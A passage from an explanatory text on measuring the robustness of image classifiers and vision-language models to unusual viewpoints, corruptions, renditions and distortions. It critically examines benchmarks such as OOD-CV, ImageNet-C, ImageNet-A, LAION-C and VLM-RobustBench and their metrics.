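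The benchmark covers 10 categories, including cars, chairs and aeroplanes. *OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) enlarged it and added occlusion by pasting cut-out animals, plants and people over 40 to 60% of each object.

The table shows the ordinary score for each task and how many points it dropped under each factor. The classifier is ResNet-50, which received cropped objects, so Borji's objection about clutter mostly doesn't apply. The detector is Faster R-CNN. The last column is for a network that estimates an object's 3D orientation, and an estimate within 30 degrees counts as correct.

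| | Classification, OOD-CV | Classification, OOD-CV-v2 | Detection, OOD-CV | Detection, OOD-CV-v2 | 3D orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score | 85.2 | 83.9 | 72.6 | 40.6 | 62.4 |
| Drop: pose | 11.4 | 7.8 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 17.2 |
| Drop: shape | 12.0 | 15.2 | 11.0 | 5.7 | 18.9 |
| Drop: texture | 9.0 | 16.3 | 16.3 | 6.0 | 11.0 |
| Drop: context | 6.5 | 18.8 | 37.0 | 13.6 | 11.6 |
| Drop: weather | 16.0 | 12.4 | 21.9 | 12.3 | 12.9 |
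| Drop: occlusion | – | 25.4 | – | 30.6 | 20.8 |

The two detection columns use different versions of average precision, so each drop is comparable only with the ordinary score above it. For 3D orientation, the two papers report identical scores on the five factors they share.

The ranking of the factors changed when the set grew. In the first set, unusual context had the smallest effect on the classifier (6.5 points). In the second, only occlusion had a larger effect than context (18.8 points). No common scale measures both how unusual a pose is and how unusual a background is. Each drop therefore depends heavily on which photographs the searches returned, and the table can't show which factor is hardest in general.

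The classifier's pose result is also less reliable because Zhao and colleagues pretrained the network on ImageNet, the source of some PASCAL3D+ photographs. The pretraining data may therefore have included the held-out poses, or even some of the test photographs. The orientation network was trained from scratch, so its 17.2-point drop is better evidence about new poses.

Unusual factors can lower accuracy more together than their separate effects suggest. In the first set, unusual pose alone lowered the classifier's accuracy from 85.2% to 73.8%, and unusual context alone lowered it to 78.7%. If each factor removed the same share of correct answers as it does alone, accuracy with both would be about 68%, but Zhao and colleagues measured 60.7%. Some of the difference may come from harder pictures, because the combined test uses different photographs.

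AugMix, a training method that blends heavily altered copies of an image with the original, raised accuracy on images with unusual weather from 69.2% to 75.2%, but accuracy on unusual poses fell slightly from 73.8% to 73.3%. Robustness to changes in appearance is therefore poor evidence of robustness to changes in pose.

Photographs can also cover many viewpoints but few unfamiliar ones. Someone who films a bench while walking around it captures its back but rarely its underside. Abbas and Deny took about 10,000 images from CO3D, a collection of such videos of everyday objects. Networks scored 5.2 points lower on these images, on average, than on ordinary photographs of the same categories, and four networks trained on very large datasets did nearly as well on the CO3D images as on the ordinary photographs. The average drop was 29.5 points on the rendered poses described below.

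### Rendered 3D objects

A renderer starts from a mesh, a surface made of small triangles with images of paint, metal or fur mapped onto it. The evaluator sets the object's orientation, the lights, the camera and the background, and the renderer computes the picture. Unlike a photographer, the evaluator can turn the object without changing anything else.

Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 meshes and kept the 30 best. They placed each object at random positions and orientations against a plain grey background and repeated the test under bright, medium and dark lighting. Lighting made little difference to accuracy, which was very low throughout.

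Since distance also varied in that test, a second experiment measured the effect of rotation separately. The experiment started with poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly and changed one setting at a time to a random new value. Changing the pitch (tipping the object forwards or backwards) made the classifier fail in a median of 83% of cases, compared with 81% for roll (tipping it sideways) and 69% for yaw (turning it on the spot). Changing only the distance caused failure in 81% of cases, which shows that distance had also contributed substantially to the original result.

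Abbas and Deny controlled rotation more tightly, in four steps:

1. They placed each of 17 objects upright by hand, at a fixed distance from the camera.
2. They chose three rotations that would produce unusual poses. For a truck they left out turning on the spot, because that only shows ordinary views of a truck.
3. They turned the object through a full circle in steps of two degrees for each rotation.
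4. They rendered every pose on three backgrounds, two of them photographs of places where the object might normally appear and one plain grey.

This produced 27,540 images. The 1,683 images within 10 degrees of upright became the ordinary test, and the rest became the test of unusual poses. The worst of the 38 networks lost 45.5 points of accuracy. Accuracy was lowest at a rotation of 90 degrees and partly recovered towards 180, possibly because at 180 degrees the camera often sees a familiar side of the object upside down, while at 90 degrees it may see the top or the underside.

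Abbas and Deny accepted only meshes that ResNet-50 recognized more than 90% of the time when upright, so a failure on a turned object is unlikely to come from a badly made mesh. The results may not hold for objects that are harder to recognize upright.

Rotating an object about one axis at a time produces only a small fraction of its possible orientations. When Abbas and Deny rotated objects about all three axes at once, accuracy fell by another 6 to 16.5 points. When they also shrank the objects, accuracy was 24.5 to 78.2 points lower than on upright objects. For most networks, multiplying the accuracy on rotated objects by the accuracy on shrunken ones predicted the combined result well. For example, a network with 80% accuracy on rotated objects and 90% on shrunken ones would get about 72% on objects that were both rotated and shrunken.

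Rendering also allows tests on far more objects. In *Objaverse*, Deitke, Schwenk and colleagues (2022) collected more than 800,000 3D models from the website Sketchfab and sorted about 47,000 of them into 1,156 categories. They rendered each categorized object in 12 random orientations and tested seven CLIP models on the images. They measured the share of all images that each CLIP model got right and the share of objects that it got right in at least one of the 12 images. The second score is meant to approximate the model's accuracy on a canonical view.

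| CLIP model | Random view correct (%) | At least one of 12 views correct (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI data | 29.1 | 52.3 | 23.2 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B data | 32.9 | 52.1 | 19.2 |
| ViT-H/14, LAION-2B data | 32.3 | 50.1 | 17.8 |

Deitke and colleagues interpret the difference as a dramatic loss of accuracy on unusual orientations. The difference is a poor measure of that loss, because a model will almost always score higher with 12 attempts than with one. A model that gets half of all images right at random, whatever the orientation, would get at least one of 12 right with probability $1 - 0.5^{12}$, or over 99.9%. The difference would be about 50 points, even though orientation has no effect on the model.

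Successes are concentrated in certain objects. If OpenAI's ViT-L/14 had an independent 29.1% chance of being right on each image, it would get at least one of an object's 12 images right for about 98% of objects, but it did so for only 52.3%. It failed in all 12 orientations for the rest, and for many of these objects the cause may be an odd artistic style or a confusing category rather than the orientation.

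The choice of objects may also have affected the scores. Deitke and colleagues selected candidates partly by running a CLIP model on the preview picture each object's creator had chosen, which favors objects that CLIP recognizes from a good angle. An evaluator could render one upright, canonical view of each object to avoid the problem with the 12-view score, but would still need to choose the objects without using CLIP.

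The objects in all these tests appear on a flat background, so they cast no shadows on the scene around them. Game engines can render the whole scene in 3D. Florian Bordes and colleagues at Meta used the Unreal Engine to make PUG, a family of photorealistic test sets released in 2023. One set shows objects from ImageNet categories and separately varies factors such as camera angle, object orientation, size, texture, lighting and background. Evaluators can therefore compare the effect of turning the camera with that of turning the object while keeping the rest of the scene the same.

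### Spreading cameras evenly over a sphere

Two angles give the position of a camera on a sphere around an object, pointing at the object's center. The azimuth φ is the camera's direction around the object, and the elevation θ is its angle above or below the horizontal, from −90° to 90°.

Drawing both angles uniformly puts too many cameras near the top and bottom. Circles of equal elevation get smaller towards the poles, like lines of latitude on a globe, but each receives the same number of cameras. The share of the sphere's surface above elevation θ is

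$$\frac{1 - \sin\theta}{2}$$

If camera positions are spread evenly over a sphere around the object, 0.76% of them are more than 80 degrees above the horizontal. Sampling the elevation angle uniformly between -90 and 90 degrees puts 10/180, or 5.6%, of the cameras there, about seven times too many. If a model does badly on overhead views, its average score will be too low.

To sample the sphere evenly, draw a number u uniformly between −1 and 1, draw φ uniformly from the full circle, and set

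$$\theta = \arcsin(u)$$

An evaluator who wants N fixed positions can place them along a spiral that is close to even:

$$\sin\theta_i = 1 - \frac{2i+1}{N}, \qquad \varphi_i = 137.5^\circ \times i, \qquad i = 0, \dots, N-1$$

The camera can also roll about its line of sight, which rotates the image without showing a different side of the object. Combining evenly sampled camera positions with uniformly sampled roll angles gives an even sample of all orientations.

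Alcorn and colleagues drew yaw, pitch and roll uniformly and independently, which doesn't sample orientations evenly. When the middle of the three rotations reaches 90 degrees, the other two turn the object about the same axis, so many combinations of angles give the same orientation and it is sampled too often. Correcting for this could raise an object's accuracy by a factor of at most π/2, because no orientation is underrepresented by more than that. The median accuracy would rise from 3.09% to at most 4.9%, so the uneven sampling can't explain the low accuracy.

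Even an ideal sample of the sphere may be the wrong one for a particular use. It gives the underside of a car as much weight as the roof, whereas a camera at a road junction sees the roof much more often. If $c(v)$ is 1 when the model is right from viewpoint v and 0 when it is wrong, then average accuracy is

$$A_Q = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim Q}[c(v)]$$

where Q is the distribution of viewpoints. A reported average means little unless the evaluator also states Q. Storing the viewpoint with each answer lets others compute the average for a different Q.

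### Searching for the worst viewpoint

Instead of sampling viewpoints, a program can look for ones at which a model fails. Alcorn and colleagues described a pose by six numbers w, three for rotation and three for position. They then looked for the pose that made the classifier most confident in a chosen wrong answer t:

$$w^* = \arg\max_w f_t(R(w))$$

R(w) is the picture rendered from pose w, and $f_t$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class t. One method changed each number in w slightly up and down, measured the effect on the classifier's output, and moved the pose in the direction that increased the probability of t. It repeated this for 100 steps.

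This method produced the chosen wrong answer in a median of 92% of attempts, compared with 78% for a random search that concentrated on promising distances. The targets were the 50 most frequent mistakes for each object, so all were errors already known to occur. Random search did nearly as well because the classifier failed on most poses, and a guided search becomes more useful when failures are rare.

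ViewFool, which Yinpeng Dong and colleagues introduced in 2022, searches for viewpoints of real objects. It starts with photographs of an object from many angles and trains a neural radiance field, a network that can render the object from new angles. ViewFool then looks for a distribution p of viewpoints at which the classifier does badly:

$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\,[L(f(R(v)), y)] + \lambda H(p)$$

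The first term is the average loss for an object with correct label y. The second term is the entropy H(p) multiplied by a weight λ, which favors a broad distribution of viewpoints. Without the second term, the search could settle on a single viewpoint, and the model might classify the object correctly as soon as the camera moved slightly. Dong and colleagues used ViewFool to build ImageNet-V, a fixed set of images from viewpoints found this way. Classifiers did much worse on these images than on ordinary ones.

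A search of this kind can exploit faults in the renderer. A radiance field often produces blurred or distorted images at angles far from its original photographs, and the search cannot separate classifier failures caused by distortion from those caused by an unfamiliar view. Someone should inspect the images it finds, or photograph the real object from the same viewpoints.

Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy answer different questions. The worst case for one object is

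$$A_{\min} = \min_v c(v)$$

Suppose one model fails on 1% of viewpoints and another on 40%. Both have a worst-case accuracy of 0, although the first is far more reliable when the object is seen from random angles. The worst case matters more if somebody can choose the viewpoint to fool the model, or if a single failure would have serious consequences. The average is the right measure of how often a deployed model will make mistakes, provided that Q matches what its camera will capture.

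A worst-case result also depends on how thoroughly the program searched. If a model fails on 1% of viewpoints, 100 random tries have a 63% chance of finding a failure and 300 have a 95% chance. A search that finds no failures therefore doesn't prove the model works from every angle, and two models' results are comparable only if both models were searched with the same effort. Reusing viewpoints found for one model to compare it with others is unfair to that model, because the search selected them for its mistakes.

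Alcorn and colleagues report that a change in pitch of only 8.02 degrees can cause a misclassification. They tried 100 random changes from each starting pose, recorded the smallest one that caused a failure, and took medians. The figure therefore describes a near-worst case, and a typical tilt of 8 degrees may do no harm.

Worst-case views can also be used for training. In 2024, Shouwei Ruan and colleagues introduced Omniview-Tuning, which fine-tunes CLIP and similar VLMs on more than four million captioned images of over 100,000 objects from multiple viewpoints. The method selects the views whose internal representations differ most from those of other views of the same object, then trains the model to make these representations more similar. Because the tuned model has trained on unusual views, its score on a viewpoint test is comparable only with those of models that had similar training.

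### Ruling out other explanations

**Symmetric objects.** A plain vase looks the same from every azimuth, so 36 pictures taken around it count as only one test. Alcorn and colleagues found that Inception-v3 was far more accurate across poses on ball-like objects, which they had left out of their main set. A test with many balls and vases will make a model look robust to viewpoint. An evaluator can compare rendered views of each object, remove near-duplicates, and report symmetric objects separately. Even distinct views of one object are not independent, which affects the error bars.

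Some viewpoints hide the part that identifies an object. Abbas and Deny note that a jeep seen from below could be any sort of car. With a mesh, the evaluator can mark the triangles that identify the object, such as those in a hammerhead shark's head, and count how many of their pixels are visible in each image. Views below a chosen minimum go into a separate group. The evaluator should set this minimum before looking at any model's answers, to avoid the temptation to call every failure ambiguous. People can also judge whether a view is recognizable, and Ollikka and Abbas tested people on rendered poses of this kind.

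To check for rendering artifacts, Alcorn and colleagues compared 56 renderings with photographs of the same real objects in matching poses. Inception-v3 gave the same answer to both in 71.43% of pairs, so the rendering changed its answer in more than a quarter. They also rendered objects similar to those in photographs of unusual poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified, using the same poses, and the classifier failed on 98.3% of these renderings. This is little evidence that the renderings are realistic, because the classifier also failed on about 97% of random poses. Matched pairs that include photographs the model classifies correctly are more informative.

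A mesh can also look good from the front and bad from below, because its maker may have left the underside blank. Checking only the upright view would miss this, so someone has to look at the meshes from the angles the test uses.

**Background cues.** In Abbas and Deny's experiments, the best networks recognized objects in unusual poses better against a grey background than against a photograph, while most of the weaker ones did worse. They think a tipped-over object in an upright scene confuses strong networks, whereas the scene gives weak ones some help. The choice of background could therefore change the measured gap between two networks. They also rotated the background while keeping the object upright. This did not affect the best networks, but weaker ones lost some accuracy. A viewpoint test needs at least a plain background and a natural one, with separate scores for each.

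For every unusual view, the test should include an ordinary (canonical) view of the same object with the same lighting, distance and background. Alcorn and colleagues' experiment lacked this match. Inception-v3 correctly classified 83.23% of upright renderings and a median of 3.09% of random poses, but the difference can't be attributed to rotation alone. The upright objects were centered and close to the camera on a white background, while the others were at random positions and distances on a grey one, and the lighting also differed.

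Abbas and Deny's upright images come from the same rendering series as their unusual poses, so their 29.5-point average drop is much better evidence about rotation than ObjectNet's drop. Photographers can make similar pairs by keeping the camera on a tripod and photographing a chair upright and then on its side. ObjectNet has no such pairs, so even a perfect correction for clutter would not show how much of its drop comes from viewpoint.

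## Building tests from corruptions, styles and contexts

Software can easily make matched pairs of ordinary and changed images. For example, a program can add fog or blur to a photograph of a bus while the bus, the viewpoint and the background stay the same. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C this way in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, and many later tests follow its design.

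### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs:

| Category | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each type comes in five severities, so every photograph has 75 corrupted copies.

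Some corruptions are harder than others at the same severity. Fog often hides the object, while extra brightness usually doesn't. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet. If $E_{s,c}$ is the model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error (CE) and mean corruption error (mCE) are

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \text{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15} \text{CE}_c$$

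ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%. This means that it made about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, not that it got 76.7% of the images wrong.

A model can get a low mCE just by being more accurate on all images, clean ones included. A second measure, the relative corruption error, counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} (E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}})}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} (E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}})}$$

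Suppose a model gets 24% of clean images wrong, and 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% of foggy ones as the fog thickens, while AlexNet gets 44% wrong on clean images and 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% on foggy ones. The model's corruption error is 250/350, or 71%, which looks like an improvement over AlexNet. But its relative corruption error is 130/130, or 100%, because fog raises both models' error rates by the same amount.

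The results for real models were similar. ResNet-50's relative mCE was 105%, so corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more than AlexNet's, and Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness had barely changed between the two. DenseNet-121 made slightly more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%) but had a lower mCE (73.4%) and relative mCE (92.8%).

Comparing mCE scores from different papers is risky. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have processed the images in slightly different ways, and it reports the plain average error as well as the mCE. The mCE also gives all 15 corruptions equal weight. Images from a delivery van's camera will have motion blur far more often than impulse noise, so an evaluation for that camera would be more useful if it weighted each corruption's error by how often the corruption occurs.

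Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 test corruptions and ask researchers who do so to disclose it. They supply four extra corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for choosing between versions of a model. These serve the same purpose as a validation hospital but are less distinct from the test, because speckle noise resembles the test's noise corruptions.

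### Drawings, toys and sketches

ImageNet-R is the set of paintings, toys and other renditions from *The Many Faces of Robustness*. ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9% of them. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*. It contains only sketch-like images and was made to match ImageNet's validation set in categories and size. They were working on networks that rely less on color and fine texture, and a black-and-white sketch removes most of both while keeping the outline.

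Neither set has matched pairs. A cartoon giraffe isn't a drawing of any giraffe in the ordinary test, and it may have a shorter neck, a blank background and a pose the artist chose because it is easy to recognize. Some of these differences make the image harder and others easier. The drop from photographs to renditions therefore measures the combined effect of style and all these other differences.

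The early scores are now mainly of historical interest. In 2021, OpenAI reported that its best CLIP model classified about 89% of ImageNet-R images correctly, though CLIP's training data included many renditions.

### Images chosen because a model failed on them

Another way to get hard images is to collect many photographs and keep those that a model gets wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A like this:

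1. They downloaded photographs of 200 ImageNet classes from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, using the labels and tags that users had added.
2. They ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each photograph. They deleted the photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.
3. They kept at most 15 examples of any one confusion, such as a Persian cat mistaken for a lynx.
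4. They picked out clear pictures of a single class by hand.

The result was 7,500 unaltered photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students could classify about 90% of them. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% on standard ImageNet pictures of the same classes, but did far worse here:

| Model | Relation to the networks used for selection | Accuracy on ImageNet-A (%) |
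|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Same design, trained again from scratch | 2.2 |
| ResNet-152 | Same design with more layers | 6.1 |
| ResNet-50 with ImageNet-21K | Same design, pretrained on about ten times as much data | 11.4 |
| Res2Net-50 | Same design with different internal blocks | 14.6 |
| DeiT-small | Vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches | 19.0 |
| DeiT-base | Larger vision transformer | 28.2 |

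Like worst-case viewpoints reused to compare models, images selected because one model misclassifies them are unfair to that model and to similar models. Suppose models A and B each classify 90% of a large collection correctly, and a test contains only the images A got wrong. A scores 0%. B scores 90% if its mistakes are unrelated to A's, but 20% if it makes 80% of the same mistakes. The two models are equally accurate on the full collection, so B's test score measures how much its mistakes overlap with A's.

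Scores in the table rise as the models become less like the ones used for selection. Hendrycks and colleagues interpret this as a sign that better architectures improve robustness. That may be right, but part of the rise could come from the dissimilarity alone. Even DeiT-base misclassified more than 70% of the images, so the failures do carry over to other designs.

ImageNet-A also can't be used to estimate how often a model fails on ordinary photographs. For the dragonfly class, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 pictures. Filtering with two networks left 8,925, limiting repeated confusions left 1,452, and 80 went into the test. The first filter removed 89% of the pictures because at least one network had some success with them. Each picture had twenty chances to be classified correctly, so that 89% isn't an accuracy. As with unusual poses, estimating the failure rate would require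 a random sample, in this case drawn before any filtering.

Many of the errors on ImageNet-A involve context. Classifiers labeled hummingbird feeders as hummingbirds and associated snow with shovels. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) attributes the mistakes to complicated, rarely photographed scenes and to classifiers' blind spots. Unlike OOD-CV, ImageNet-A doesn't label which factor is unusual in each image, so its scores can't be broken down by background, pose and texture. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on 80% of the set still had an accuracy below 2% on the remaining 20%, which suggests that the errors don't share one cause that training could easily correct.

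These scores are old too. The CLIP model that did well on ImageNet-R got about 77% of ImageNet-A right.

### Distortions meant to be new to web-trained models

Blur, noise and drawings are all over the internet, so Li and colleagues designed six stranger distortions for LAION-C:

| Distortion | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces tiles of the image with other pictures of similar average color |
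| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as short, bent lines in the local colors |
| Glitched | Shifts parts of the image sideways and separates the color channels |
| Luminance checkerboard | Makes alternate cells of a grid lighter and darker |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles and stars |
| Stickers | Pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs |

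The test set contains 131,040 images, made by applying each distortion at five severities to 273 ImageNet photographs from each of 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and tool. The evaluation covered 58 vision models. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both since superseded, were tested on smaller samples.

Li and colleagues give three arguments that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is. The first is that they searched LAION for ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similar pictures. This is good evidence that ImageNet-C is no longer new to models trained on LAION, but not much evidence about LAION-C. The search they describe didn't look for mosaics or glitch art, which are established visual styles, and LAION-C's glitch effect was inspired by a public program on GitHub.

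The same models did much better on ImageNet-C than on LAION-C, but this gap doesn't show that LAION-C's distortions are rarer on the web. Li and colleagues made LAION-C difficult by design, choosing distortions that challenged models in early tests and then adjusting the severities until either people or a vision transformer fell to chance at the highest level. Thickening ordinary fog until the object disappears would make fog just as difficult, without making it any rarer on the web.

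For the distance argument, they ran a CLIP-trained encoder on the images and compared the resulting features using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). If two image sets have average features $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, with covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ describing their spread, then

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

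The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Both tests start from ImageNet photographs, so the difference probably reflects the distortions. However, it also depends on which features one CLIP encoder detects. An encoder that fails to recognize an image may give it unusual features for that reason, in which case distance and difficulty are not fully independent evidence.

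FID also compares whole collections. LAION-400M could contain 40,000 mosaics, one image in 10,000, with almost no effect on its average or spread, and a model could still learn from them. Li and colleagues' evidence makes it plausible that their distortions are rarer on the web than blur, but doesn't show that the distortions are absent from it.

### What the LAION-C scores mean

Some LAION-C images are so distorted that it may be impossible to recover the correct label. Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H, a large vision transformer, on more than 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with LAION-C's six distortions. Its average accuracy on distorted images rose from 57% to 88%, while accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

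The images therefore contain enough information for a network fine-tuned on them, but this information need not come from the object. At the highest severity, stickers cover about 92% of the object on average. Li and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned network uses cues that people wouldn't use, and they think that models in general use what remains of the background.

They also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory. Each person practiced on clean images and on other distortions, then classified 600 images. Each image appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the person then had 2 seconds to click one of 16 icons. High scores earned a bonus. The 11,400 trials gave about 380 for each distortion at each severity.

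The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the severities. EVA-G had the highest average of the models reported in detail. Random guessing would score about 6%.

| | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Luminance | Shapes | Stickers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 19.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 50.2 |
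| GPT-4o | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
| EVA-G | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| ViT-H after fine-tuning | 80.6 | 93.6 | 96.8 | 97.8 | 89.8 | 67.4 | 87.7 |
| Average person | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 47.0 |
| Best person | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |

Li and colleagues describe a paradigm shift, from people outperforming models to the best models matching or beating the best people. Most of EVA-G's lead comes from the checkerboard, the shapes and the stickers. The best person still beat it on mosaics and glitched images. The best-person row combines different people, because each person saw only two of the six distortions.

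The shapes and stickers hide the most of the object, so a model's advantage there may come from processing the background quickly rather than from recognizing the object better. People might also have done better with more than 2.5 seconds. Models and people tended to fail on different images. Their error consistency, which is 1 if two observers fail on exactly the same images and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts, never exceeded about 0.45.

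### Distorted images with questions attached

A vision-language model (VLM) can sometimes answer a question correctly without using the image, so robustness tests have to account for this. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open-weight VLMs on 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which mostly asks about what is visible in a picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which asks academic questions that need more reasoning.

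The benchmark has 49 alterations. Forty-two come in three severities, and the other seven, such as flipping the image, are either on or off, which makes 133 settings. The results below are for the nine models that answered MMBench questions without a reasoning step.

Some changes that look severe had almost no effect. The strongest JPEG compression lowered the Qwen and InternVL models' scores by less than one percentage point on average, too little to distinguish from chance with 869 questions. Enlarging the image sixfold, however, lowered scores by 26 to 34 points, depending on the model, and the strongest elastic stretching lowered them by 23 to 29. Even the mildest frosted-glass blur lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, more than its stronger versions did.

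Saxena and colleagues hypothesize that these distortions disturb the small patches into which the models divide an image, whereas compression leaves the spatial layout intact. The enlargement result needs further checking, because enlarging a picture shouldn't remove information. Some of the performance loss may come from how the software crops or resizes very large images.

The blur result may also come from how the benchmark sets severity. It varies only the amount of smoothing in its frosted-glass effect, and more smoothing might hide the jagged edges that cause the models' errors. If so, the severity labels are in the wrong order, at least for this effect.

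Two of the on-off changes, flipping the image upside down and inverting its colors, can alter the correct answer. They lowered scores by 10.3 and 10.1 points respectively. A model that calls an inverted red bus "cyan" has described the picture accurately but would be marked wrong under the original answer key. Saxena and colleagues don't report having people check that the answers still hold, so part of these two losses may not be a failure of the models.

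To measure how much a model depends on the image, they also asked the questions with the image removed. They define visual gain (VG) and relative corruption error (RCE) as

$$\text{VG} = \text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{no image}}, \qquad \text{RCE} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{altered}}}{\text{VG}}$$

An RCE of 100% here means that the model does no better with the altered image than with no image. This RCE differs from the relative corruption error in ImageNet-C, which compares a model with AlexNet.

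Qwen3-VL-8B lost a larger share of the image's benefit on MMMU-Pro than on MMBench, although its smaller drop in score makes it look much more robust on MMMU-Pro. Its worst alteration lowered its score by 30.2 points on MMBench and 9.0 on MMMU-Pro. Access to the image had raised its score by 48.2 points on MMBench and 11.4 on MMMU-Pro, so the worst alteration removed 63% and 79% of that benefit, respectively. The drop on MMMU-Pro was small because the model could often answer or guess the questions without the image.

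The ratio is also unstable when the visual gain is small. Qwen3-VL-4B's visual gain on MMMU-Pro was 7.1 points, and with 532 questions the sampling error is a sizeable fraction of that. Two alterations gave the model an RCE slightly above 100%. Saxena and colleagues interpret this as the altered images misleading the model, but chance could easily account for the excess.

They also calculated an mCE for each model, using Gemma-3-12B as the baseline instead of AlexNet. Qwen3-VL-30B had the best mCE on MMBench, 62.9%. On clean images, it got 9.3% of the questions wrong and Gemma got 14.7% wrong, a ratio of 63.3%. Its low mCE therefore almost entirely reflects its accuracy on clean images.

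### Whether robustness carries over

Training experiments suggest that a model that copes with fog may not cope with drawings or overhead views, so one corruption test is probably not enough. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite 2016 work by Igor Vasiljevic and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on one type of blur was not enough to handle other types.

Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced training on images with the textures of paintings to make networks rely less on texture. This method lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 69.3%, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 percentage points. ImageNet-A is especially hard for ResNet-50 because its images were chosen to make that model fail, though another training method, CutMix, added about 5 points on the same set.

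*The Many Faces of Robustness* tested several methods on several kinds of shift. Using larger models and training on heavily altered images helped with changes in texture and fine image detail, including the renditions in ImageNet-R. They did not help with some other changes, such as photographs from different countries, and no method helped consistently. On clothing photographs with changes such as a different camera viewpoint, the methods performed about as well as the baseline.

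ImageNet-P, the companion to ImageNet-C, comes closer to testing changes in viewpoint. It contains short sequences in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame, for example by sliding, rotating or tilting, and measures how often the model's prediction changes. Two network designs that process an image at several scales reduced the mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to about 73% but did not noticeably help on ImageNet-P. Tilting a flat photograph doesn't reveal a new side of the object, so neither dataset can replace a viewpoint test.

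The newer results show the same unevenness within a single benchmark. Stickers and geometric shapes both hide most of the object, but of two models Li and colleagues tested, the one that did better with stickers did worse with shapes. An evaluator who tested only one kind of covering would therefore have picked the wrong model for the other. BEiT-v2-L got 43.8% with stickers and 11.8% with shapes, while a ViT-L pretrained as part of CLIP got 22.4% and 55.4%.

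The agreement is better across many models. Li and colleagues compared how 40 models ranked on ImageNet-C and LAION-C and found a Kendall's tau of 0.66. If there were no ties, the two tests put about 83% of model pairs in the same order. All 40 models had scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, and including weaker ones would probably have raised tau. But models that are better at recognizing clean photographs tend to do better on both tests, so some of this agreement would appear even if robustness to one set of distortions were unrelated to robustness to the other.

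## Turning accuracies into a measure of robustness

A model that recognizes more objects in ordinary photographs will usually recognize more in altered ones too, even if it is no more robust. Several measures are designed to separate robustness from general accuracy, and which of two models ranks as more robust can depend on the measure used.

### Two models that keep changing places

Suppose a test shows an object and offers four possible names. Model A gets 90% right from ordinary viewpoints and 72% from unusual ones. Model B gets 50% and 41%.

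| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unusual views | 72% | 41% | A |
| Robustness gap | 18 points | 9 points | B |
| Relative retention | 80% | 82% | B |
| Chance-corrected accuracy on unusual views | 63% | 21% | A |
| Relative retention after chance correction | 72% | 64% | A |

Relative retention is accuracy on unusual views divided by accuracy on ordinary ones. The chance correction estimates how many answers the model knew. If a model knows a share s of the answers and guesses evenly among k options on the rest, its accuracy is $p = s + (1-s)/k$. Solving for s gives

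$$s = \frac{p - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

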